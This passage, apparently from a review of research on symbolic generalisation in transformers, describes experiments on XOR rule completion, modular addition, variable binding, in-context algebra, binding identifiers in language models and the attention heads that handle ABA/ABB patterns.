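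Suppose the missing line is 110, for which the answer is 0. Training never corrects the model's predictions for cells where this pattern occurs. But the model has to predict four rows in succession, using each predicted row as the input for the next. If it wrongly predicts 1 for 110, the error can change its predictions for three cells in the following row, and training does correct the predictions for any of those cells where other patterns occur. Gray confirmed that two rows always contain enough information to work out the hidden values, while one row does not.

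Similarity to known cases points to the wrong answer:

| Difference from 110 | Patterns | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| Two cells | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| Three cells | 001 | 1 |

The closest patterns all have the answer 1, as do four of the seven known patterns. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods therefore fail on XOR.

A two-layer transformer often succeeded. In the next table, a run counts as successful if its accuracy on the hidden patterns was at least 70%. Rule D is more complicated, since it uses five cells and so has 32 lines. With soft feedback, the model passes on probabilities such as 0.8, while with rounded feedback it passes on 0 or 1.

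| Rule | Hidden lines | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, each line in turn | 1 of 8 | Soft feedback, 50 rounds | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, the six lines that never succeeded at first | 1 of 8 | Soft feedback, 220 rounds | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Soft feedback | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Rounded feedback | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | One row only | 0 of 10 |

Each missing XOR line has only two possible answers, so lucky guesses could account for some successes. Luck is unlikely to explain the longer runs, because four of the six lines succeeded in all ten runs. The other two succeeded in three and four runs. The comparison between kinds of feedback used Rule D, for which there is no proof that similarity fails. In a separate test on another three-cell rule, rounded feedback succeeded in 10 of 60 runs on lines where a vote of the three nearest patterns was wrong.

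Gray also examined two models that predicted the missing line perfectly. A simple classifier could partly recover the neighbouring cells' values from the model's internal state after the first layer, and recover the XOR answer with 98.4% accuracy after the second. This suggests that the first layer gathers the inputs and the second combines them.

Gray also fitted a polynomial to the models' outputs and found the interaction terms expected of XOR. This fit is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any function of eight patterns exactly, so the models could equally contain an eight-line table. Gray's proof that a transformer can compute any such rule uses one hidden unit for each line of the table. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can fill in a missing line from its consequences, but not that it infers the line from a pattern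 in the other seven.

### A withheld pair of operators

The second test used seven operations, including XOR, AND and shifting the binary digits left or right, on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The model received four numbers, a, b, c and d. Applying one operation to a and b, then a second operation to that result and c, gives d. The model had to identify both operations, then write out a calculation that applied the second one to a fifth number. There are 49 ordered pairs of operations, and each model trained on 48 of them.

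Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8% over all 49 choices of pair, with averages for individual choices ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. In the four cases Gray studied most closely, accuracy was much lower when the model had to name the operations without writing out the calculation.

The test used only familiar operations, in new combinations. A program that first learned a table for each operation and then tried every pair scored over 99% on the pairs for which Gray reports results, so the training data contained enough information for a near-perfect score. Replacing the operation symbols with arbitrary letters made little difference, but each model learned its embeddings from scratch, so this doesn't test whether a trained model can handle renamed symbols.

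Gray presents both experiments as an existence proof. They refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar training cases, but they do not show how often large language models go beyond such interpolation. In ordinary text, the indirect evidence for a missing rule is noisier, and nobody controls which cases a model has seen. In the XOR experiment, accuracy on the missing line began to rise only after accuracy on the visible lines reached about 85%. It is unknown whether language models have a similar threshold.

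### Modular addition

A network can learn a general rule that is still tied to particular symbols. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a standard version of modular addition in which the divisor is 97 and each number from 0 to 96 is a separate token with its own learned embedding. Networks can learn to answer pairs absent from training, often long after memorising the training pairs.

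Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how one such transformer does this. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) explains that the network treats addition as rotation around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. This method calculates the answer, so it works for any pair of numbers whose angles the network has learned.

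However, like doubling, modular addition fails the renaming condition because it depends on the numbers' values. Only 96 of the 97! possible renamings preserve all the sums, and each of them multiplies every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 97.

If a new token, Q, stands for 5, the network has no learned angle for Q and so cannot add it to anything. No learner could do so without more information, because nothing indicates which number Q represents. A person who sees Q + 3 = 8 can work out Q and use it in other sums. A network with fixed embeddings would have to infer the value from context, as in experiments on algebra with symbols whose meaning changes. The same-different task does not require knowing Q's value, since QQ is a matching pair whatever Q means.

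Even for familiar numbers, this kind of generalisation can depend on which cases are missing. Hu and colleagues trained five small transformers on addition modulo 59, using settings that had previously led networks to represent numbers as angles. They withheld a square containing about 8% of the pairs, and holes appeared again. A network that had learned the circular method exactly would have had no holes. Hu and colleagues report only accuracy for these networks, so it is unclear whether the networks learned the angles imperfectly or used another method.

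High accuracy can also hide which rule a network uses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous three, modulo 127. From the fifth number onwards, doubling the previous number and subtracting the one four places before the number being predicted gives the same answer. The transformers readily learned this kind of shortcut but struggled with the original rule, which they needed to predict the fourth number.

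### What each kind of test can detect

Withholding cases allows tests of rules that depend on what symbols mean, such as arithmetic, where a wholly new symbol would have no correct answer. Every symbol has trained embeddings and has usually been a correct output, so unfamiliar symbols cannot explain a failure. But a network can pass such a test using features tied to each familiar symbol, as in modular addition. Testing whether the rule works without those features requires an unseen symbol or a familiar one with a new meaning.

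Experimenters who withhold cases but no symbols have to guess which cases the model would have used. A hole shows that the model needed the missing cases, but the absence of a hole may only mean that it relied on others, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge for the pre-trained Llama model. Withholding a symbol avoids this guess because it removes every case that contains the symbol.

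## Experiments on variable binding

Telling ABA from ABB takes only a comparison between symbols, but following even a short computer program takes more. Suppose a program reads "a=3, b=a, c=7, d=b" and the question is what d equals. Worked by hand:

1. The line that assigns d is "d=b", so d has the value of b.
2. The line that assigns b is "b=a", so b has the value of a.
3. The line that assigns a is "a=3", so the answer is 3.

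Every step includes a test for sameness, because the b in "d=b" has to match the b at the start of "b=a". The solver must also store which value goes with which name, keep the pairs separate so that 7 stays with c, and use the result of one look-up to begin the next. All this is part of variable binding. The task satisfies the second renaming condition, because renaming the variables leaves the answer at 3, while changing the 3 to 8 changes the answer to 8.

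Shortcuts can still produce correct answers. A network that always picks the first number in the program gets this example right, while picking the last number gives the wrong answer, 7. The memory networks described earlier have a component built for binding, whereas a transformer has to learn to bind variables using attention.

### A transformer trained on programs

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs and no other text. Each program had 16 assignments followed by a query. The variables had single-letter names and digits as values. Equal numbers of programs required tracing the queried variable back through one, two, three or four assignments to find its value.

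The other assignments formed distracting chains, some separate from the queried chain and some branching off it. The researchers often made the distracting chains long because models in earlier trials had learned to pick the value at the end of the longest chain.

Training went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Outputs a digit, but has no consistent way of choosing it |
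| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Favours the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked so well because the generated programs always assign a number on line 1, which has no earlier variable to refer to, and their long chains tend to start near the top. Five more training runs from different random starts went through the same phases.

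### Following a number through the network

To find out how the trained model worked, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. For example, a program might contain "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q", and the model has to give the value of z. The researchers changed the 8 to another digit, ran the model on both versions, and copied the internal state at one position and layer from the changed run into the original run. If the model then answered with the new digit, the copied state must have carried that digit.

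When the answer was not on line 1, the number generally moved along the chain. Between layers 6 and 9, attention heads moved it from the 8 to the b in "q=b" and then to the q in "z=q". By layer 10 it was at the z in the query, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the final colon, where the model gives its answer. One head took part in two of these moves, so the model seems to reuse an operation along the chain.

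The model kept using the line-1 shortcut alongside this mechanism, while the line-2 shortcut faded. When the answer was on line 1, the first layers usually copied the number directly to the final colon, and patching that position changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. The model used the systematic method only where this shortcut would have failed.

This leftover shortcut caused errors that were not reflected in the 99.9% score. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model stayed accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A single network can therefore follow a rule for some inputs and use a format-specific shortcut for others.

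Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 assignments, and accuracy stayed high when the answer was not near the top. This is hard to reconcile with the patching results. A number that moves one assignment per layer cannot cover 13 assignments in 12 layers, and even in programs with four hops, the patching signal disappeared after the second assignment in the chain. Perhaps the model resolves several references at once. The long chains may also have been easier in one respect, because if these programs had the usual 16 assignments, only three could be distractors.

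The researchers used simple classifiers to look for a full table of current values at the end of each line. The best classifier recovered 31% of the assigned values and the complete table only 9% of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. However, the query comes last and attention cannot reach later text, so the model cannot select the bindings it will need while it processes the assignments. More likely, the values are spread over many positions, with each value stored at its own assignment.

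The main test used new combinations of familiar symbols, the easiest kind of novelty to handle. A stricter version withheld 10% of the 260 possible letter-digit pairs from training, so that "k=7", for example, might never appear there. Accuracy hardly changed. However, all 26 letters had trained embeddings, so the experiment did not test unseen names. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested those with much shorter programs.

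### Why binding emerges late

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) offers an explanation for the long delay before systematic binding. A transformer first learns frequent local patterns, such as where "=" and ";" go, and its attention concentrates on those tokens. The training signal for attending to any other token is proportional to the attention that token already receives. If a punctuation mark's attention score is 10 higher than the relevant variable's, the variable's attention weight is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so training barely changes its score.

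In a small transformer trained on artificial code, attention focused first on punctuation and then shifted to the variables, just as accuracy rose. A similar shift may explain the sudden improvement in the program experiment, but nobody has shown this, and the model there was stuck on a shortcut about line numbers rather than on punctuation.

### Symbols with new meanings in every sequence

In standard modular addition, a network can store each number's value in its embedding. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, made this impossible by giving the tokens new meanings in every sequence.

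Their task uses groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, like adding hours on a clock. The operation is associative, meaning that (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every other unchanged, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. The training groups had 3 to 10 elements. Some worked like clock addition, and others described the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon.

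For each sequence, the researchers picked one or more groups and randomly assigned their elements to 16 tokens. The model then read up to 200 facts such as "ab=c" and had to predict the answers. The token "a" might be the identity in one sequence and a reflection of a square in the next, so memorising that "ab" gives "c" is useless beyond the current sequence.

With 200 facts, the model could answer about 90% of questions by copying a fact it had already seen. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested it on sequences without the queried fact or its reverse. A four-layer transformer was still nearly perfect, so they tested five strategies that could explain its success. For each strategy, they built sequences containing the facts it requires. The examples in the table all answer "ab=".

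| Strategy | Example | Accuracy with 50 facts | With 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | "ab=c" appeared earlier | 100% | 100% |
| Copying in reverse order | "ba=c" appeared earlier | 98% | 99% |
| Recognising the identity | "db=d" shows that b changes nothing, so the answer is a | 99% | 100% |
| Cancellation | In a group of a, b, c and d, "aa=b", "ac=d" and "cb=a" leave only c | 97% | 92% |
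| Associativity | "de=b", "ad=f" and "fe=c" together give c | 60.2% | 56.5% |

Cancellation works like the sudoku rule that no number repeats in a row or column. Combining a with two different elements never gives the same result, so "aa=b" rules out b as the answer to "ab=", and "ac=d" rules out d. Similarly, "cb=a" rules out a, because no other element can give a when combined with b.

High accuracy on these sequences doesn't prove that the model used the intended strategy, so the researchers also intervened on its internal states:

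- **Copying.** One attention head did nearly all of it. Transferring this head's output from a sequence where copying was possible to one where it was not raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91. No other head had an effect above 0.08.
- **Identity.** One head raised the scores of both tokens in the question, and another lowered the score of the known identity. Pushing the model's state in one particular direction made it answer with a token from the question 99.2% of the time, even though neither was correct.
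- **Cancellation.** Two heads attended to earlier answers that shared a token with the question in the same position, and lowered those answers' scores. Exchanging a small part of the model's state between two sequences changed which tokens it treated as possible answers.

The copying head did not always follow the rule. In the groups of rotations and reflections, ab and ba can differ, but the head often copied the answer to ba when the question was ab. In 97% of cases it favoured the token it attended to, although that token was correct in only 32.5% of cases.

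Todd and colleagues then tested the model on algebraic structures absent from training, again with no answers it could copy. The model was nearly perfect on three new eight-element groups. It also did well on a semigroup, which must be associative but need not have an identity or inverses. Its accuracy reached at most 50% on a quasigroup, where cancellation holds but associativity may not, and was near zero on a magma, which can have any operation.

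The last two scores partly reflect questions that no learner could answer. In an arbitrary magma, known facts don't constrain a missing one, and some quasigroup questions are undetermined for the same reason. On quasigroup questions that cancellation could settle, the model reached 100% with about 50 facts. It had learned a method that carried over to any structure with the right property.

This experiment tests familiar symbols in new roles. All 16 tokens appeared throughout training, but their roles changed from one sequence to the next. For a stricter test, the researchers also kept one token from ever standing for the identity in training. Data diversity helped here too, as models trained on more groups per sequence tended to learn faster and score higher on questions they could not answer by copying.

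### Binding identifiers in pretrained models

Both of these transformers were trained on a single artificial task. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for binding in general-purpose language models. In their main example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model must connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

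They found that the models mark each pair with a binding identifier, an internal tag that does not depend on the words in the pair. For the pair numbered k, the states at the name e and the country a are approximately

state of name = f(e) + b(k)

state of country = g(a) + c(k).

Here f(e) and g(a) represent the words themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the tags. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

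If this is right, swapping only the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to one country's state and subtracted it from the other's, without changing the words' own vectors. The table gives accuracy on the original text for LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta.

| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
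|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

After the intervention, accuracy fell to almost zero, which means the model consistently gave the other person's answer. If the intervention had only made the model's answers random, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

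Tags from one task often worked in another. With three pairs, accuracy on the capitals task was 88% with its own tags, 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. With no tags it was 30%, about the same as guessing. The effect was stronger in larger models, but in one question-answering task the models used a different mechanism.

These experiments put familiar names and countries in new combinations. The tags were independent of the words, which suggests that they could work for other words. Li and Webb tested this more directly by estimating the tags from half the entities and applying them to the other half.

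### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) report in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tags largely record the order in which pairs appear. They gave models texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the states for the boxes lay along a line in the order the text mentioned them.

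Moving the state for Box Z along this line changed the model's answer about the box's contents. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". The steps did not always line up with the boxes, so the model sometimes skipped an item or repeated one. Dai and colleagues distinguish the boxes' order from their positions in the text, and they also added filler words that shifted the positions without changing the order.

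An order tag such as "second box" is abstract in the sense used here because it applies whatever the box's name or contents. But each tag must stay distinct from its neighbours, which becomes difficult in long lists.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed how much this matters. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups of related words. Consider an original text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, with a question about Tim. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the model's state at the end of the second text into its run on the original. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

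| Content of the copied state | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second person | Jam |
| Name: Ann | Ale |
| Pointer to the answer: pie | Pie |

For groups at the beginning or end of a list, position almost completely determined the answer. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The position signal was less precise there, so many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, and the models relied more on names and pointers.

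Pointers are useful because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" therefore cannot contain anything about "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find a pointer to Tim and then use it to retrieve the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple formula that adds the three signals, and compared its predicted answer probabilities with those of a 2-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95. A version using only position, treated as an exact index, scored 0.44, worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

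This corrects the earlier account, but binding still differs from memorisation. To look up Ann's drink by her name, the model must match the name in the question with a name in the text, as the program task also requires. These experiments again used familiar words in new combinations, so it remains unclear how well this matching works for names with poorly trained embeddings.

Two other papers examine the signals in finer detail. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates order from word identity in attention queries and keys, and intervenes on each. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies entities with several attributes each, and describes a grid indexed by entity and by relation, such as where someone lives. Moving an attribute's state to another cell makes the model use that attribute to answer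 a different question. Both papers use familiar symbols in new combinations.

Models that also process images use order too. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked five models about objects arranged in a row or column. The language part of each model could build its own order tags, but most of the information came from the image-processing part, which had already encoded the layout. These tests, too, mostly rearranged familiar kinds of objects.

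### A world small enough to test completely

Large models receive so much training that it is hard to know which combinations are new to them. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (Ootani, 2026) avoids this problem by using transformers with about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters and a world of only 256 states. Each state has one object on the left and one on the right, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. There are four types of question, such as "colour of left", and the study tests every question in every state.

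Training included three of the four question types but left out "shape of right". The network had learned to report shapes from questions about the left object, and to report on the right object from questions about its colour. It had to combine these two abilities to answer the withheld type. Those questions combined familiar symbols in a new way, and they were demanding because training included no examples of that type.

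Ootani supplied the state in five forms, including a written description, separate codes for each property, and codes that mixed the properties. The networks were almost perfect on the trained questions, except with the most heavily mixed code, where they scored 88.5%. On the question type withheld from training, average accuracy was between 14.6% and 22.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

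The networks often treated "shape of right" much like "shape of left", even when the correct answer was available in their internal state. With three of the five forms, a simple classifier could read the right-hand object's shape from that state about 95% of the time. Yet for two of these forms, changing the left-hand object's shape changed the answer to match it in 71% and 86% of cases, while changing the right-hand object's shape did so only about 20% of the time.

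A little training on the withheld type made a large difference. When Ootani added 20% of its questions, about 51 of the 256, to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to between 82% and 96% for the four forms that were easy to read, but reached only 48% for the heavily mixed code.

A corrected version of the paper from July 2026 withdraws two claims. One was that networks briefly succeeded on the withheld type early in training. That result came from selecting each run's best moment, which raises the average even if every run performs at chance. The other was that sharing input weights between properties helped networks learn from a few examples. The apparent benefit disappeared when Ootani changed where the state entered the network.

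The failure reflects this training set more than transformers in general. With only three question types, a network can learn a separate look-up for each, and treating "shape" and "right" as reusable parts would not improve its performance in training. The program experiment had far too many possible programs for a look-up table. That model was also thousands of times larger, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of data from that of size. But when Ootani made the networks about 25 times larger without changing the data, they still did no better than chance on the withheld questions.

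## What happens inside transformers that follow ABA and ABB

To continue an ABA or ABB pattern, a language model has to bind arbitrary tokens to placeholders and work out from examples which placeholder comes next. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each.

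One prompt has two complete lines, "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", and an unfinished third line, "ks ^ ixe ^". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under ABB it would be "ixe". The tokens are random, so associations between them don't help. With two examples per prompt, the model was right 95% of the time.

### Three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer in three stages, using different attention heads for each:

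1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn tokens into placeholders. At the second "iac", such a head finds the matching "iac" at the start of the line. It copies the position of the match ("first in the line") and not the token, which gives the second "iac" a code for A. In an ABB line the match is in second place, so the third token gets a code for B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, continue the pattern over placeholders. At the final "^", they attend to the third token of each complete line, pick up the code for A, and predict that A comes next.
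3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, turn the placeholder back into a token. They use A as a pointer to the first token of the unfinished line and copy "ks".

The first stage works much like the Abstractor, whose designers made it pass on positions instead of content. Llama developed a similar mechanism during training.

### Patching, attention and similarity

The researchers located these heads by activation patching, using prompts like the following (without the separators).

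| Pattern | First line | Second line | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The first two prompts have the same answer, and their complete lines end in the same tokens. If a head's output represents a token, copying it from the ABB prompt into the first ABA prompt should change nothing. If it represents a placeholder, copying it should replace A with B and shift the model's prediction towards "ixe". To find heads that carry the token itself, the researchers patched between the two ABA prompts, which differ only in the order of the last two tokens.

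The effect of a patch is how far it moves the new answer's score relative to the old one's. For example, if "ixe" starts 5 points behind "ks" and ends 3 points behind, the effect is 2. Patching between ABA and ABB prompts had an effect in early layers at the third token of each complete line, and in middle layers at the final "^". Patching between the two ABA prompts had an effect in late layers at the final "^". These three groups of heads barely overlapped.

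The heads also attended to the positions that the proposal predicts. Abstraction heads attended from the third token to its match, more sharply in the second line than in the first. Induction heads attended from the final "^" to the third tokens of the complete lines, and retrieval heads attended to the token they had to copy.

Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. Outputs should be similar whenever the placeholder is the same if they represent placeholders, or whenever the token is the same if they represent tokens. The table gives the correlation between the measured similarities and each prediction.

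| Heads | Same placeholder | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads' outputs retain some information about the tokens. Even so, a simple classifier trained to tell A from B on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens. This worked for both abstraction and induction heads, so both represent A and B partly in a way that doesn't depend on the tokens.

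The model also depends on these heads. Disabling the ones with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all the heads in the model to cause the same drop.

These prompts put familiar tokens in new combinations, so they do not test wholly unseen symbols.

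### Other models and tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other models. With ten examples per prompt, all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect and had abstraction, induction and retrieval heads. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no abstraction heads, though they had the other two kinds. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma 2 has about 2 billion, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The amount and kind of training data may matter more.

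The same order of stages appeared in Llama-3.1 70B when it had to continue letter patterns, such as turning "i j k" into "i j l", and when it had to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. However, the tasks often relied on different heads. Induction heads' scores on the ABA and ABB task had a correlation of 0.42 with their scores on letter patterns and −0.63 with their scores on synonyms and antonyms.

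Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, report a compatible result for Qwen3. They wrote four-word patterns in two vocabularies with no words in common, so ABBA might be "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. A classifier trained to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so patching is stronger evidence about how the model reaches its answer.

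Small models can learn this kind of task too. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model learned an abstract template and used it to produce correct output.

### What the examples in a prompt do

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found evidence in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that the examples in a prompt strengthen a mechanism the model already has, rather than causing the model to assemble one. All three stages were detectable with a single example, even though Gemma then completed only 17% of ABA prompts correctly. With ten examples, it completed 99% correctly. Mostly the same heads were involved with ten examples as with one, but the effects of some were up to eight times as large.

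Wessel then copied the outputs of these heads from a ten-example run into a one-example run, which raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. Copying outputs could also work when the prompt had no examples. A prompt of only two tokens has no correct answer, and Gemma almost never repeated the first token. After Wessel copied in the outputs of 16 heads from an ABA run, Gemma repeated the first token 56% of the time. With outputs from an ABB run, it repeated the second token 73% of the time.

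Wessel also tested whether the induction heads' output depends on the tokens, by copying it from prompts that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. In the Llama model, accuracy on ABA with one example was 83% whether or not the tokens matched. Different tokens gave 69% of the improvement that matching tokens gave in Gemma, and 52% in Qwen. The heads' code for the rule was therefore almost independent of the tokens in Llama, but only partly independent in Gemma and Qwen.

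Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over many ABA prompts and summed the averages to get one vector for the rule. Adding a scaled-up version of this vector to prompts without examples raised the share of ABA answers from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads disabled, the share was only 13% even when the vector was added. The vector appears to supply the rule, while the retrieval heads are still needed to find the token.

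### Training models from scratch

Pre-trained models were trained on too much text for anyone to tell what led to these mechanisms. Li and Webb therefore took the design of the smallest GPT-2 and trained networks from random weights on only pattern problems. Each problem has one complete example followed by the first two tokens of another. The answer to "K M K P Q" is P because the example follows ABA, while the answer to "K M M P Q" is Q because the example follows ABB.

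The trained models developed abstraction heads, but not the induction and retrieval heads found in Llama. They held P and Q in separate parts of the internal state at the last position. The following layers then moved one or the other, depending on the rule, into the part that determines the output. The experiments are therefore more informative about how a network learns to infer a rule than about how language models apply one.

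### The flip rate

Li and Webb's main measure is the flip rate. They averaged the model's internal state at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the state at that position, in every layer, to

new state = old state − ABA average + ABB average.

On an ABB prompt they did the reverse. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the model then gives the other rule's answer. For example, "K M K P Q" counts as a flip only if the model now answers Q.

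A high flip rate means a single code for the rule works for all the tokens tested. It doesn't show how the network arrives at that code, because a separate match detector for each token could produce the same code. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the task, or it may compare the tokens at a later position, which this intervention does not change.

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
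|---|---|---|
| Training examples, with 10,000 tokens | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Tokens, with two rules | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

The flip rate was higher with more diverse data in every comparison, but in two of them diversity was not the only difference. The ten rules are five-token patterns such as ABABA, while the two rules have three tokens, so pattern length could explain part of the gap in flip rate.

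The number of examples also determines how many different tokens appear in training. Each problem uses four different tokens, so 200 examples contain at most 800 of the 10,000. Fewer than one test problem in 20,000 would consist entirely of familiar tokens, compared with a little over half after training on 5,000 examples. The models trained on the fewest examples also failed completely on new problems. Their low flip rate probably reflects the difficulty of unseen tokens as much as the lack of an abstract code.

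### High accuracy without an abstract code

The last row of the table avoids this problem because every model in that comparison learned the task. Li and Webb tied some of the tokens to a role, so that half of these appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B. When all the tokens are tied, the model can identify the rule from the third token alone. If K appears only as A, any example that ends in K must follow ABA, so the model doesn't need to compare K with the tokens before it.

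Accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind stayed near 100% however many tokens were tied. The flip rate meanwhile fell from 98% to near 0%. An ordinary test with withheld problems would have missed the difference completely. (The 98% is far above the 5% for 100 tokens and two rules, so these models must have had a larger vocabulary or more training.)

Li and Webb exposed the shortcut by swapping the two groups of tokens at test time. Suppose K and P appeared only as A in training, and M and Q only as B. One swapped problem is "M K M Q P", which follows ABA, so the answer is Q. A model that has learned to repeat the last token whenever the example (here "M K M") ends in a B-only token will answer P. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on this test when no tokens had been tied to A or B in training, but failed when all had been.

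Biased training data do not always lead to a biased solution. Models with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every token had been tied to a role in training, where memorising those roles would have been just as accurate. Perhaps learning the role of each of 10,000 tokens is harder than learning to compare two of them.

### A late switch

With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the models reached high accuracy while the flip rate was still close to zero. After enough further training, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. Networks that learn modular addition can also change their solution late in training, but their test accuracy jumps when they do. The models here were already accurate on new problems, and only the intervention revealed the change.

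Li and Webb describe the early solution as statistical, but do not work out what it computes. A list of 50 matching tokens would be enough to recognise the rule in every possible example, much like the list of 26 good words in the letter task.

A much smaller model, with two layers and about half a million parameters, took longer to become accurate but seemed to skip the early solution. Its flip rate was already 96% when it first reached high accuracy, compared with 0% for the full-size model. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. This explanation is incomplete, since half a million parameters should be more than enough to store a list of 50 tokens. The models were trained without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights cannot have caused the late switch.

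### Altered transformers and a plain network

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help with symbols, training every version on 10,000 tokens.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feed-forward weights for each position | 100% |
| One table of weights for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| A small network in place of the query-key product | About 90% |
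| Fully connected network without attention | 100% |

The fully connected network needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. As with the transformer, its flip rate fell as more tokens were tied, and reversed roles caused errors with 100 tokens but not with 10,000. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data rather than the architecture is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

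This does not contradict the proofs that fully connected networks cannot extend a rule to unseen symbols, because the test problems drew their tokens from the same vocabulary as the training problems. In the comparison of architectures, each network trained on five million problems, so it would have seen each of the 10,000 tokens about 2,000 times.

The fully connected network and all the altered transformers used the same embedding table for every position, a feature that the proofs exclude. The experiments therefore show that a network can do without attention, but do not show whether it can do without shared embeddings. It would be worth repeating the test with a separate table for each position and with some tokens withheld from training.

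### Binding entities to attributes

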